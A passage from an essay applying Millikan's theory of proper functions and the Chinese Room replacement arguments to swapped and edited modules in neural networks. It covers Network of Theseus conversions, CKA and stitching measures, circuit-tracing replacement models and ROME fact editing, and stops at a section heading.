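In living bodies, a replacement part usually doesn't get its function from the part it replaces. When a surgeon removes a piece of a liver, the remaining cells divide and restore much of the lost tissue. In *Inheritance of features*, Mameli (2005) uses the term "sub-individual-level inheritance" for inheritance between things smaller than an organism, such as cells. He places two entities in the same biological lineage only if one is an ancestor of the other. The new liver cells descend from the cells the surgeon left behind, not from the ones removed, and they would have the same functions if the removed cells had never existed.

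A salamander that loses a leg can grow another. If the old leg had broken and healed crooked, we would still expect the new one to grow straight, so by the counterfactual test the new leg is not a copy of the old one. Both legs have their function because the animal's genes have the function of building legs.

Spare parts for machines are similar. A new brake pad is copied from a drawing or prototype, so it would not reproduce a chip in the worn pad. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (2024) describes how the philosophers Parsons and Carlson adapt the idea of proper function to such objects. They replace ancestors with similar predecessors that met a need in the marketplace, and reproduction with manufacture, distribution or preservation. The new pad is for slowing the car because earlier pads of that type slowed cars, which is why people bought them and factories kept making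 them. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* warns against borrowing too much from biology. It argues that selection does not pick out proper functions correctly and that fitness has no cultural analogue, and it recommends studying how people reproduce and use things. Explaining the brake pad's function does not require a notion of fitness, but it does require some explanation of why people make more pads, which is hard to give without mentioning that pads work.

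A new part can have the same function as the old one either because it copies the old one or because both come from a common source. For legs the common source is the genes, and for brake pads it is the drawing. A trained module has neither, and often the module itself is the only record of how it works. The nearest thing to a common source is the training text together with the rest of the network.

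### Five ways to replace a module

Copying the weights to new hardware is the easiest case. Each new weight gets its value from the corresponding old one, so the two sets of weights belong to a first-order family. The new weights inherit the old ones' function if training kept the old weights because of what they did, and if somebody copied the network because it worked. Weights that did nothing are copied too, but still have no function. Nobody copies the activations that make up the Poland state. The new weights produce them whenever somebody asks about Poland, roughly as genes produce a heart, so the state belongs to a higher-order family. If the transfer corrupts some of the weights, the damaged module keeps its function but performs it badly. The definitions are less clear about a rotated copy, which depends entirely on the original but shares few of its numbers. It does share the original's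 behaviour and the distances between its states, and since these made the original useful, the copy should inherit the function too.

In the next case engineers train the new module to imitate the old one's activations. Let $F$ be the old module, $G_\theta$ the new one with weights $\theta$, and $x$ the activations that enter it. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average distance between the outputs of the two modules:

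$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,d\big(G_\theta(x),\,F(x)\big)\big].$$

The old module $F$ appears in the formula, so if $F$ had given a different output for some $x$, training would have pushed $G$ towards that output instead. $G$ is therefore a copy of $F$ in its outputs, even if it has a different design and none of its weights correspond to any in $F$, as when Subramaniam and colleagues replaced attention modules with recurrent layers. The states that $G$ adds to the residual stream inherit the function, provided that $F$'s success is part of why the engineers chose to imitate it. The neurons inside $G$ do not inherit it, because they have no counterparts in $F$, though they may have derived functions because they help to produce the outputs. This training also copies any idle patterns in $F$'s output, which still have no function.

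It is unclear whether $G$ inherits $F$'s function for very unusual sentences. Imitation training uses a limited set of inputs, so for such a sentence nothing may have made $G$'s output depend on $F$'s. If $G$ then confuses Slovakia with Poland where $F$ would not have, one could say that $G$ is a malformed copy and has malfunctioned, or that it inherited no function for such sentences. It is also unclear how closely $G$ must imitate $F$ to inherit its function. Engineers might stop the training after a few steps, when $G$ resembles $F$ only slightly, and Millikan's clause about malformed items gives no threshold.

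Engineers could instead leave the old module out of the training and train the new one only on the task. If $y$ is the next token and $p_C$ the probability that the later layers $C$ give it, the quantity to minimise is now

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log p_C\big(y \mid x + G_\theta(x)\big)\big].$$

$F$ does not appear here, so $G$ would have turned out the same if the engineers had scrambled $F$ just before discarding it. This suggests that $G$ inherits nothing from $F$. But $C$ does appear, and it was trained while $F$ was in place. If $F$ had used a different direction for "Warsaw" from the beginning, $C$ would have learned to read that direction, and $G$ would now have to use it. $F$ therefore affects $G$ through the later layers. It is doubtful that this amounts to reproduction, because Millikan requires causation to run straight from the model to the copy, and during the original training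 $C$ shaped $F$ as much as $F$ shaped $C$.

If training can confer functions at all, the new module $G$ gets one even without inheriting it from the old module $F$, because $G$'s own training keeps the weights that help to predict "Warsaw". This would be a new function of the same type as the old one, much as wings evolved separately in birds and bats. If $G$ at first produces "Lima" for Poland during training, it is malfunctioning if it inherited its function from $F$. But if its function has to come from its own training, it has not acquired one yet, so it can fail only at what the engineers want it to do. Shea (2003) argued in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that what a state in a trained network represents depends partly on the circumstances in which it developed. If so, a module retrained on different text may acquire states with slightly different contents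 even though they lead to the same answers.

An engineer might also write the module by hand, as a table that adds the right pattern for the capital whenever it detects a country. If she measures what $F$ adds for each country and enters that in the table, she has copied $F$'s outputs. This is still copying even though it depends on her understanding, since people also copy words by understanding them. If she instead looks up the capitals in an atlas, the table takes only its way of encoding capitals from the old network, and its function of supplying them comes from her intention.

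These two grounds can conflict. She might test $F$ only on Poland, France and Japan, where the capital is also the largest city, and conclude that it supplies largest cities. If she then copies its patterns for those countries and adds the largest city for the rest, the network answers "Istanbul" for Turkey. That answer fits her intention but not the function of the module she was copying. For Millikan, either ground is close to sufficient for a function, so the table may have both functions, and the definitions do not rank them.

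A replacement module could also match the old one by chance. Suppose somebody fills it with random numbers and installs it untested, and it happens to compute exactly what the old one did. Millikan considers a similar case, a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by cosmic accident. The double's heart pumps blood, but she denies that pumping is its proper function, because the heart is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function produced it. She accepts that many people will think this is wrong, but replies that her definition describes what functions are in the actual world, as chemistry describes what gold is. She compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. By the same reasoning, the chance module has no function when it is installed.

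The reply works fairly well for accidental matches. Each feed-forward module in GPT-2 Medium has more than eight million weights, so engineers will never have to classify a module that matches by chance. Task-trained modules are a harder case for the theory, because they are easy to make and it is unclear whether they inherit anything.

A module that arose by chance can have a function if somebody chose it. If engineers generate many random modules, test them and keep the one that works, its success in the tests explains why it is in the network. On Garson's account, it would then have a selected function because of its differential retention. On Millikan's account, it would have only a derived function, which comes from the engineers' purpose. If somebody later copied it for its results, the copies would acquire a direct function.

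### The part, its place and the whole system

The function could belong to the module's position in the network rather than, as assumed so far, to the module itself. Anything placed between the attention module of layer 19 and the later layers would then have the function of supplying capitals, so all five replacements would have it as soon as they were installed.

The philosopher Robert Cummins's notion of function fits this idea. He defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a containing system that we want to explain. The part's history is irrelevant, so modules that contribute the same thing have the same function. But as Millikan points out, Cummins functions don't allow for malfunction. Clouds have the Cummins function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces none is not defective. Similarly, a new module that supplied "Lima" for Poland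 would not be failing at its function, because it would lack the disposition that constitutes that function. Cummins functions also depend on which capacity we choose. A washing machine can clean clothes or rattle the dishes in the cupboard, and its parts have different functions depending on which capacity we want to explain. For a place in the network to have a function that its occupant can fail to perform, something has to determine what the place is for.

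The later layers could give the replacement part its function, because they stay in place and keep their training history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in Millikan's theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer uses it. The representation's content is the condition it must correspond to for the consumer to do its job in the way that led to such consumers being preserved. For example, beavers slap the water with their tails to warn others, and the others dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so the splash represents danger. In the network, training preserved the later layers partly because they raised the probability of "Warsaw" when a certain pattern reached them and the text was about Poland. They can succeed in the same way now only if the pattern still corresponds to the text being about Poland. The later layers therefore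 determine what a pattern in that place has to correspond to, however the module that produced it came about.

But this may not be enough to make the pattern a representation. Millikan also requires that selection or learning designed the producer and the consumer to cooperate. If a branch falls into the pond, the beavers may dive just as they would for a tail slap, but the branch has not given a false alarm. The chance module is like the branch. Copied weights and imitation-trained modules meet the requirement through the modules they copy, which learned to work with these same consumers. The task-trained module comes to meet it during its own training. If the chance module keeps supplying the right patterns and people keep the network in service because of it, it too gradually acquires a history of cooperation, though the definitions don't specify how long this takes.

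On Shea's later account, the relevant history is that of the whole system's tasks, and whether the new module's states have content depends on what we are explaining. When we explain how the network performs the task now, even the chance module can immediately produce states with content. But only the old module took part while feedback was stabilising the network's performance, so the new module's states can't help explain that performance until it has taken part in such a period itself. The account also assumes that the same system survives the swap. Replacing one module seems to meet this condition, just as replacing an animal's liver cells does not produce a new animal.

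A network whose weights run on a thousand machines is harder to classify. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case in plants such as dandelions, whose seeds can be clones of the parent. He distinguishes the scattered genetic individual from the separately living plants that make it up, which he calls physiological individuals. One could likewise count one network or a thousand. The choice makes little difference to Millikan's theory, because copies inherit functions either way. A more serious problem arises once engineers have replaced the later layers too, because there may be no original consumers left to determine what the place is for, and the older and newer histories may support different answers.

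The words the network prints get their meaning from a different source than its internal states do. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's theory of language to chatbots and argues that their outputs are meaningful because they reproduce words that already have a function among speakers. He doubts that the models have contentful mental states of their own. If he is right, "Warsaw" means the same after a swap as before, even with the chance module in place, because the word gets its meaning from centuries of human use. The answers' meaning is therefore not evidence that the network's internal states have kept their content.

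### Is this kind of copying too loose?

Someone might object that "copying" now means very little. Transferring a file, training by imitation and taking notes on a module are physically quite different. If all of them count as copying, it may seem that any part that matches the old one has inherited its function.

A replacement can match the old part perfectly without inheriting its function, as the chance module shows. A poor imitation can still inherit the function, though it performs it badly. Whether a replacement inherits the function is determined by whether it depends on the old part in the relevant respect and whether the old part's success helps explain why anyone made the replacement.

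The objection is more serious when engineers choose a part because it matches. Suppose an engineer compares $F$ with a store of modules that other teams made for other networks, and installs the closest match. Had $F$ been different, she would have installed a different module, so the replacement seems to depend on $F$. In *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, Matthen discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between explaining why a trait is common in a population and explaining why an individual has it. If tigers without stripes starved because their prey spotted them, selection explains why most tigers have stripes. Arguably it doesn't explain why any particular tiger has them, since that tiger inherited them from striped parents. In the same way, the engineer's comparison explains why the place now contains a matching module, but not why this module matches. Its weights would have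 been the same even if $F$ had been different. So it is not a copy of $F$, and Millikan's theory can give it at most a derived function. The objection succeeds only against someone who attributes the function to the place, since on that view any part chosen because it matches would inherit the function.

Tightening the notion to require that the new part be of the same kind as the old would wrongly exclude some parts that have the same function. Matthen uses the example of the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, which Millikan had given as an example of a historical kind. If engineers in Brazil independently designed an identical car, it would not be a Valiant, and neither would an exact copy that counterfeiters sold under that name, because membership of the kind depends on the manufacturer's branding as well as on copying. But the counterfeit's brakes have the same function as the original's, which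 is to stop the car.

Whether a replacement inherits $F$'s function depends on which properties it must share with $F$. Every working replacement helps predict the next token, as $F$ did, but almost none matches every detail of $F$'s output. Millikan's definition narrows the choice to the property that explained the old part's success. If the later layers relied only on how far $F$'s output pointed in one particular direction, a new module inherits the function by copying that, even if it differs everywhere else. A module that copied everything except that direction would match $F$ closely on most measures of similarity but lack the property that gave $F$ its function. Researchers couldn't distinguish these modules by a similarity score alone, and would have to find out which parts of the old output the later layers used.

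## Swapping components for equivalents and measuring whether representations match

After swapping a component for an equivalent one, an engineer can check whether the network still gives the same answers and whether its internal states still resemble the old ones. Long before anyone converted a network part by part, philosophers argued about how much unchanged answers would prove if the parts of a brain were replaced.

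### Neurons and chips

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for handling Chinese characters so well that people outside his room think he knows the language. Zenon Pylyshyn replied with a case of gradual replacement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Chips replace more and more of your brain cells, and each chip produces the same outputs as the old cell for the same inputs. Pylyshyn wrote that you would in all likelihood keep talking just as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He meant this as an unwelcome consequence of Searle's view.

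The encyclopedia adds a patient called Otto. One of his neurons fails, and surgeons install an artificial one that Searle, still in his room, operates by radio according to a program. More neurons fail until Searle is running many of them. The remaining natural neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway, so Otto behaves as before and gives the same answer when asked whether his words still mean anything to him. Anyone who thinks his words have lost their meaning has to say when this happened. It is hard to believe that one particular neuron made the difference. If the loss was gradual, then for a long period Otto only partly meant what he said, and this had no effect on anything he reported.

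Searle rejected replies based on copying the brain's workings. He described a man who opens and shuts valves in a system of water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons, and thought it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. As the encyclopedia points out, this argument now relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything, and no longer on what the man understands, since he only keeps the system running. But in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible and said that nobody knew yet. So on his view, whether Pylyshyn's patient would go on meaning things depends on whether the chips reproduce whatever it is about neurons that produces understanding, which the right inputs and outputs don't guarantee.

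In an artificial network, the old and new parts are both programs, so they don't differ in material. If Searle is right about programs, the Poland state never stood for anything and no swap could remove its content. But his opponents also need more than unchanged behaviour to show that content survives a swap if they think content depends on history. On a selected-function theory, for example, it matters whether the chips copy the cells they replace. Pylyshyn stipulated that the chips match the cells exactly, but engineers who replace one type of component with another get an approximate match, so they have to decide how to measure it.

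### Converting a network part by part

Subramaniam and colleagues call the network they start from the "guide". In one conversion, the guide was ResNet-18, an image classifier with convolutional layers. These layers scan an image with small filters, so they respond to an edge the same way wherever it appears. The researchers replaced them with fully connected layers, which have no built-in way of handling position. The result was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a much older design known to be hard to train on photographs.

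They replaced the layers in order, from input to output. At stage $t$ the first $t$ layers are new, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of all of them together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(1 - g\big(A_i^{\text{new}}(x;\theta),\, A_i^{\text{guide}}(x)\big)\Big)\right].$$

Here $A_i$ stands for the activations of layer $i$ on a batch of inputs $x$, and $g$ is the similarity score. The final round of training on the task took 100 passes through the data. The researchers compared the result with a baseline network of the same new design, trained on the task without any matching.

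The progressive schedule made a large difference. When the researchers froze each new layer before fitting the next, small mismatches accumulated and the MLP reached only 30.73% accuracy, below the baseline. When they fitted every layer separately on the guide's own activations and then assembled the results, it reached 45.10%. A module that imitates its predecessor well on the old inputs can still fail to do so on the inputs it gets once its neighbours have changed, so a series of successful single swaps doesn't guarantee a successful conversion.

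The table gives the main scores. Image scores are the percentage of ImageNet pictures the network classifies correctly. Text scores are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens.

| Conversion | Guide | Converted, trained guide | Converted, untrained guide | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
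| ResNet-18 to MLP (accuracy) | 69.66 | 62.12 | 60.85 | 33.36 |
| DINOv2 to patch-wise MLP (accuracy) | 81.03 | 72.56 | 70.39 | 65.55 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 (accuracy) | 76.13 | 73.81 | 71.61 | 68.90 |
| GPT-2 to recurrent network (perplexity) | 37.50 | 50.58 | 58.26 | 121.19 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small (perplexity) | 22.05 | 24.98 | 25.10 | 28.01 |

Matching to a trained guide nearly doubled the MLP's accuracy and more than halved the recurrent network's perplexity. Subramaniam and colleagues describe the conversions as preserving the guide's performance, which slightly overstates the result for GPT-2, since its perplexity rose by about a third. These models are small and old, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a current one.

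DINOv2 is an image transformer that divides each picture into patches. The researchers replaced its attention modules with modules that process each patch separately, and the network still classified most pictures correctly. They found that DINOv2's original attention had mostly stayed on each patch and its neighbours, and suggest that recognising one central object may need little more. They doubt that the same swap would work for a task such as labelling every region of an image. If they are right, the new states can replace the old ones for classification but not for labelling regions, and a classification test alone wouldn't reveal this.

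The earlier *BERT-of-Theseus* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) compressed BERT by randomly swapping in smaller modules while training on the task. The new modules trained alongside the old ones but were not required to reproduce particular activations. *Network of Theseus* does impose such a requirement, so it looks like better evidence about representations, though its conversions from untrained guide networks cast doubt on that.

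### A guide that had learned nothing

For the fourth column of the table, the researchers matched the new layers to a guide with random weights. An untrained ResNet-18 classifies 0.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, the rate expected from guessing among a thousand categories. Yet the MLP matched to it reached 60.85%, only 1.27 points less than the MLP with a trained guide. The untrained guide provided about 96% of the trained guide's gain over the baseline for the MLP, and about 89% for the recurrent network.

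Subramaniam and colleagues explain this by inductive bias, a design's tendency to favour some solutions over others before training. Even with random filters, a convolutional network responds in related ways to a picture and a slightly shifted copy. A new layer that matches those responses acquires some of this tendency, which gives it a better starting point for task training. The benefit comes specifically from matching internal states. When the researchers instead used distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another's outputs, a trained guide brought the MLP to 59.13%, but an untrained one left it at 31.11%, slightly below the baseline.

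An untrained guide has no learned content to pass on, so the MLP converted with one must have learned everything it encodes about object categories in the final round of training. The network with a trained guide went through the same final round, so its good performance doesn't by itself show that it inherited any content. It may still have inherited some. The trained guide gave at least slightly better results throughout the table, and for ResNet-50 it provided nearly twice the gain of the untrained one. But the trained weights could also have given the new layers a better starting point without passing on particular content.

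The reverse conversion also suggests that the final round of training accounts for much of the converted network's accuracy. The researchers matched ResNet-18's layers to a trained MLP that classified only 32.18% of pictures correctly. The resulting ResNet-18 reached 67.54%, compared with 68.90% without any matching. Either the matching left little trace of the MLP's mistakes or the final training removed it.

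One could separate the two contributions by stopping after the matching stages, freezing the new layers, and training only a simple classifier on top of them. If learned content survives the swap, classification should be much more accurate with layers matched to the trained guide than with layers matched to the random one. Final scores after 100 passes of ordinary training can't provide this comparison.

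### Linear CKA and stitching

The similarity score $g$ in these experiments was usually linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA. It compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. For each network, one subtracts the average activation and then calculates the inner product of every pair of states, which is large and positive when two inputs produce similar states and negative when they produce opposite ones. If $K_{ij}$ is this number for inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first network and $L_{ij}$ is the number in the second, then

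$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

In this invented example, a layer has only two activations. The first is large and distinguishes Europe from South America, while the second is small and distinguishes the countries within each continent. The table shows the layer's states for four countries, followed by three possible replacements.

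| | Poland | Germany | Peru | Chile | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | 1 |
| Rotated by a quarter turn | (−1, 10) | (1, 10) | (−1, −10) | (1, −10) | 1 |
| Second number removed | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) | 0.99995 |
| First number removed | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.01 |

In the original, the inner product of the Poland and Germany states is $10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1) = 99$, and removing the second number changes it to 100. The other entries change similarly little, which is why the third row scores almost 1. But Poland and Germany now produce exactly the same state, so no later layer could produce "Warsaw" for one and "Berlin" for the other. The replacement in the last row keeps the difference between Poland and Germany but scores 0.01. If the later layers used only the second number, to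 choose between those two capitals, they would work just as well with this replacement. CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, but the later layers may depend on something that varies very little.

The rotated row scores 1, which seems right if rotation preserves content. But later layers trained on the original states would process the rotated ones incorrectly, because they take the continent from the first number and it is now in the second. A new module can therefore match the old one perfectly by CKA and still be useless to the later layers until they adjust. This is one reason a conversion that relies on CKA needs a final round of training.

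Model stitching tests more directly whether later layers can use a state. Researchers take the early layers $A$ of one network and the later layers $B$ of another, freeze both, and put a small trainable layer $S$ between them, often a single matrix. They train $S$ on the task and measure how well the combination $B(S(A(x)))$ performs. In the example, stitching would work for the second row, since $S$ can learn to turn the states back. It would fail for the third row because no matrix can separate two identical states.

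The trainable layer also limits what the test can show. Suppose a new module swapped the states for Poland and Peru, and those for Germany and Chile, so that the old later layers answered "Lima" to a question about Poland. In the four-country example, this double swap only reverses the sign of the first number. A matrix can reverse it back, so the combined network answers correctly again. Success therefore shows that the information is present and that a simple translation can make it usable, but not that the network without the translation uses the states in the same way as before.

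### Similarity by chance

A high CKA score may not indicate a resemblance worth explaining. When Subramaniam and colleagues converted GPT-2 Large into GPT-2 Small, they found that randomly initialised blocks of the small model scored 0.98 against trained blocks of the large one before any matching. They traced this to the similarity-matrix entries that compare each input with itself, which were far larger than the others, and switched to a version of CKA that leaves them out.

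*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such inflation is systematic. The expected CKA of two unrelated networks is above zero and grows roughly with $d/n$, the number of activations in each state divided by the number of inputs. Wide networks therefore look alike when tested on few inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which raises the scores of deep networks because more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely.

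Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its state for Peru might face the other network's state for Poland, and calculate the score again. After many shuffles, they take a threshold $\tau$ that chance rarely exceeds and rescale the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

If shuffled inputs reached 0.97, for example, a score of 0.98 would shrink to a third.

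Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a more local measure, neighbour overlap, which is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its ten nearest in the other. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

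Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the calibration treats the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend. They leave open whether networks converge globally. They also show that two networks can match under one measure and not under another without contradiction, because each measure compares a different relation among the inputs.

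When testing replacements, choosing a different measure helps less than one might hope. Neighbour overlap is harder to inflate by chance, but it would also miss the damage in the third row of the example. Poland's nearest neighbour is Germany both before and after the swap, even though their representations have become identical.

### What a match leaves open

Landau and Keren argue that even a better measure would not settle what a state represents or when it is in error. Suppose the old network sometimes goes into its Poland state when a text describes Slovakia. A replacement that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that gets Slovakia right, because it matches the original more closely. The score does not distinguish the mistake from the correct cases, and it would be the same whether the state represents the country or patterns of words.

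Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues to support their claim that larger models offer more accidental correlations between activations and the properties they might represent. But Gröger and colleagues measured how often two networks resemble each other by chance. Their result is a reason to be cautious about similarity scores. Landau and Keren's argument does not need it, because even a perfect and genuine match leaves open what each state represents.

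If the old state stood for Poland and the later layers are unchanged, a close enough match is reasonable evidence that the new state stands for Poland too. This inference fails in the earlier case where engineers alter only the layers after layer 18, so that the Poland state leads to "Lima". CKA at layer 18 is exactly 1, and the early layers would still work perfectly with the original later layers. If a state's content depends on how later layers use it, the content has changed without affecting either result. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the later parts of a network do with a state, and how the state contributes to success and failure on particular tasks.

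### Replacement models built for understanding

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have used swaps in a way that comes closer to this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the feed-forward modules of a language model with components that are easier to interpret. Each component contains a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of Denmark. A feature at one layer reads the residual stream there and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ is

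$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the original output $y^{\ell}$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Squared distance is stricter than CKA because it counts a rotated output as an error. The new components therefore have to supply "Warsaw" in the direction that the remaining parts of the original network use. The network also had no final training on the task to correct mismatches.

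For a small 18-layer model, the full replacement model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The researchers excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure understates agreement on ordinary text. Results elsewhere vary with the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts made for its own experiments. In *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers replaced all 32 feed-forward modules of an image generator. The new images kept the composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

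To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this model reuses the attention patterns and normalisation values from the original's run on the prompt and adds a correction at each layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the corrections make up for whatever the new components miss. The exact match is therefore weak evidence that the new components are accurate, since even a component that produced nothing would match, with the correction supplying the entire output.

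*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of the replacement. It also objects that matching outputs is a behavioural test, which can't distinguish mechanisms that behave alike. This is Pylyshyn's problem, except that researchers can inspect and intervene on both systems. In one experiment, they suppressed a feature for Texas and activated one for California, both identified in the replacement, and the original model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the original uses something like the state they had identified.

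Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of this type on a larger scale. They used the local replacement model to estimate how strongly one feature influences another, then removed the first feature's contribution in the original model and measured how much the second changed. The rankings of estimated and measured influence had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change to a state in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. So the replacement model's states have roughly the right immediate effects, but later layers of the two models process them differently.

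Ameisen and colleagues gave the model an abbreviated form of the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When they used components that could write only to their own layer, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. With components that could write to all later layers, this exchange disappeared, and features at the first layer produced the effect directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model contains the exchange, the second type of replacement misrepresents how it works. In that case, any intermediate Denmark state that a later layer relied on would be missing from the replacement, even though both networks answered "Denmark".

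## What editing a stored fact changes

Unlike a swap, an edit is meant to change one of the network's answers, such as its answer for the capital of Poland from "Warsaw" to "Kraków". The obvious description of a successful edit is that the network has a new belief about Poland, where "belief" means only something the network treats as true when it answers. Another possible description is that the internal state that stood for Poland now stands for something else, such as an imaginary country whose capital is Kraków. Choosing between these descriptions requires a closer look at what an edit does to the weights.

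### Rewriting one association

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on which much later research builds. They treat the second weight matrix of a feed-forward module as a memory that maps keys to values. If $W$ is this matrix, a key $k$ is the list of activations that enters it, and the value is the output $Wk$. To edit a fact about Poland, they take the key that the network produces at the last token of the country's name, averaged over texts that put different words before the name. They also need a new value $v^*$ that leads to the new answer. The edited matrix is

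$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

where $C = KK^\top$ and the columns of $K$ are keys collected from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The factor $v^* - Wk$ is the correction, the output the engineers want minus the current output. The row $(C^{-1}k)^\top$ determines how much of the correction the edit adds to each key's output. The denominator scales this so that the output for Poland's key changes by the whole correction, which gives $W'k = v^*$. Of all the matrices that map $k$ to $v^*$, $W'$ changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by squared distance.

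A computer search finds $v^*$ by looking for a vector that makes the network predict "Kraków" when the vector replaces the module's output at the end of the word "Poland". The search also penalises any vector that changes how the network continues the phrase "Poland is a". Meng and colleagues describe this penalty as a control on "essence drift".

A module with only two dimensions shows how such an edit can spread. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, let Poland's key be $(1,0)$, and let the new value be $(0,1)$. Then

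$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the later layers respond only to a value's direction, and turn $(1,0)$ into "Warsaw", $(0,1)$ into "Kraków" and $(0.6,0.8)$ into "Paris". France's key is $(0.6,0.8)$, which $W$ mapped to itself. The edited matrix maps it to $(0,1.4)$, which points in the same direction as $(0,1)$, so the network now gives Kraków as the capital of France too. The edit added 0.6 of Poland's correction to France's value because the inner product of the two keys is 0.6. It leaves the value unchanged only for keys at right angles to Poland's.

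Setting $C$ to the identity makes the side effect in this example larger than necessary. If $K$ contains the keys for Poland and France, then $C^{-1}k = (1,-0.75)$, whose inner product with France's key is zero. The edited matrix then has rows $(0,0.75)$ and $(1,0.25)$, and it returns the new value for Poland and the old one for France. A real module can't protect every fact this way, because it receives many more distinct keys than it has dimensions. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted side effects of edits mainly to correlations between internal states, like the one between these two keys.

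### A new belief or a new concept

Poland's key is $(1,0)$ both before and after the edit. The engineers leave the earlier layers alone, so the same texts produce the same key, and only the value it retrieves is different. This favours the view that the network has changed its belief. A person who hears that Poland has moved its capital goes on thinking about Poland, and has to if she is to disagree with someone who hasn't heard. (Meaning holism, on which a concept's content depends on all its connections with others, has trouble allowing for this.)

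However, ROME is less precise than this comparison suggests. The network computes the key before it processes any words that follow "Poland", so the key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the question. The network therefore also retrieves the new value when the sentence goes on to ask about the country's language. So the edit replaces everything that this module contributed about Poland, and the penalty for changing how the network completes "Poland is a" only roughly protects the rest. Because the module adds its value to the residual stream, the edit also changes the vectors for Poland in all later layers. Those vectors both mark the text as being about Poland and carry what the network has retrieved about it, and nobody has cleanly separated these two roles.

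The network's other answers give some evidence of whether an edit changed only a belief about Poland or also what the state stands for. If only a belief has changed, the network should still answer correctly about facts that don't depend on the capital, give the new capital when Poland is called by another name, and give answers consistent with the consequences of the new fact. If it loses the independent facts too, it is harder to maintain that the state still stands for Poland.

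Meng and colleagues give an example in which this is hard to judge. They edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine. Before the edit, the model generated text saying that he collaborated with his wife Marie on radiation research. Afterwards, the text said that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Someone who was wrong only about Curie's field would probably still know about his wife and radium, whereas the new text could be about almost any famous doctor. But GPT-2 XL often generates made-up details without any editing, so a few samples aren't enough to judge by.

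### Which other answers change

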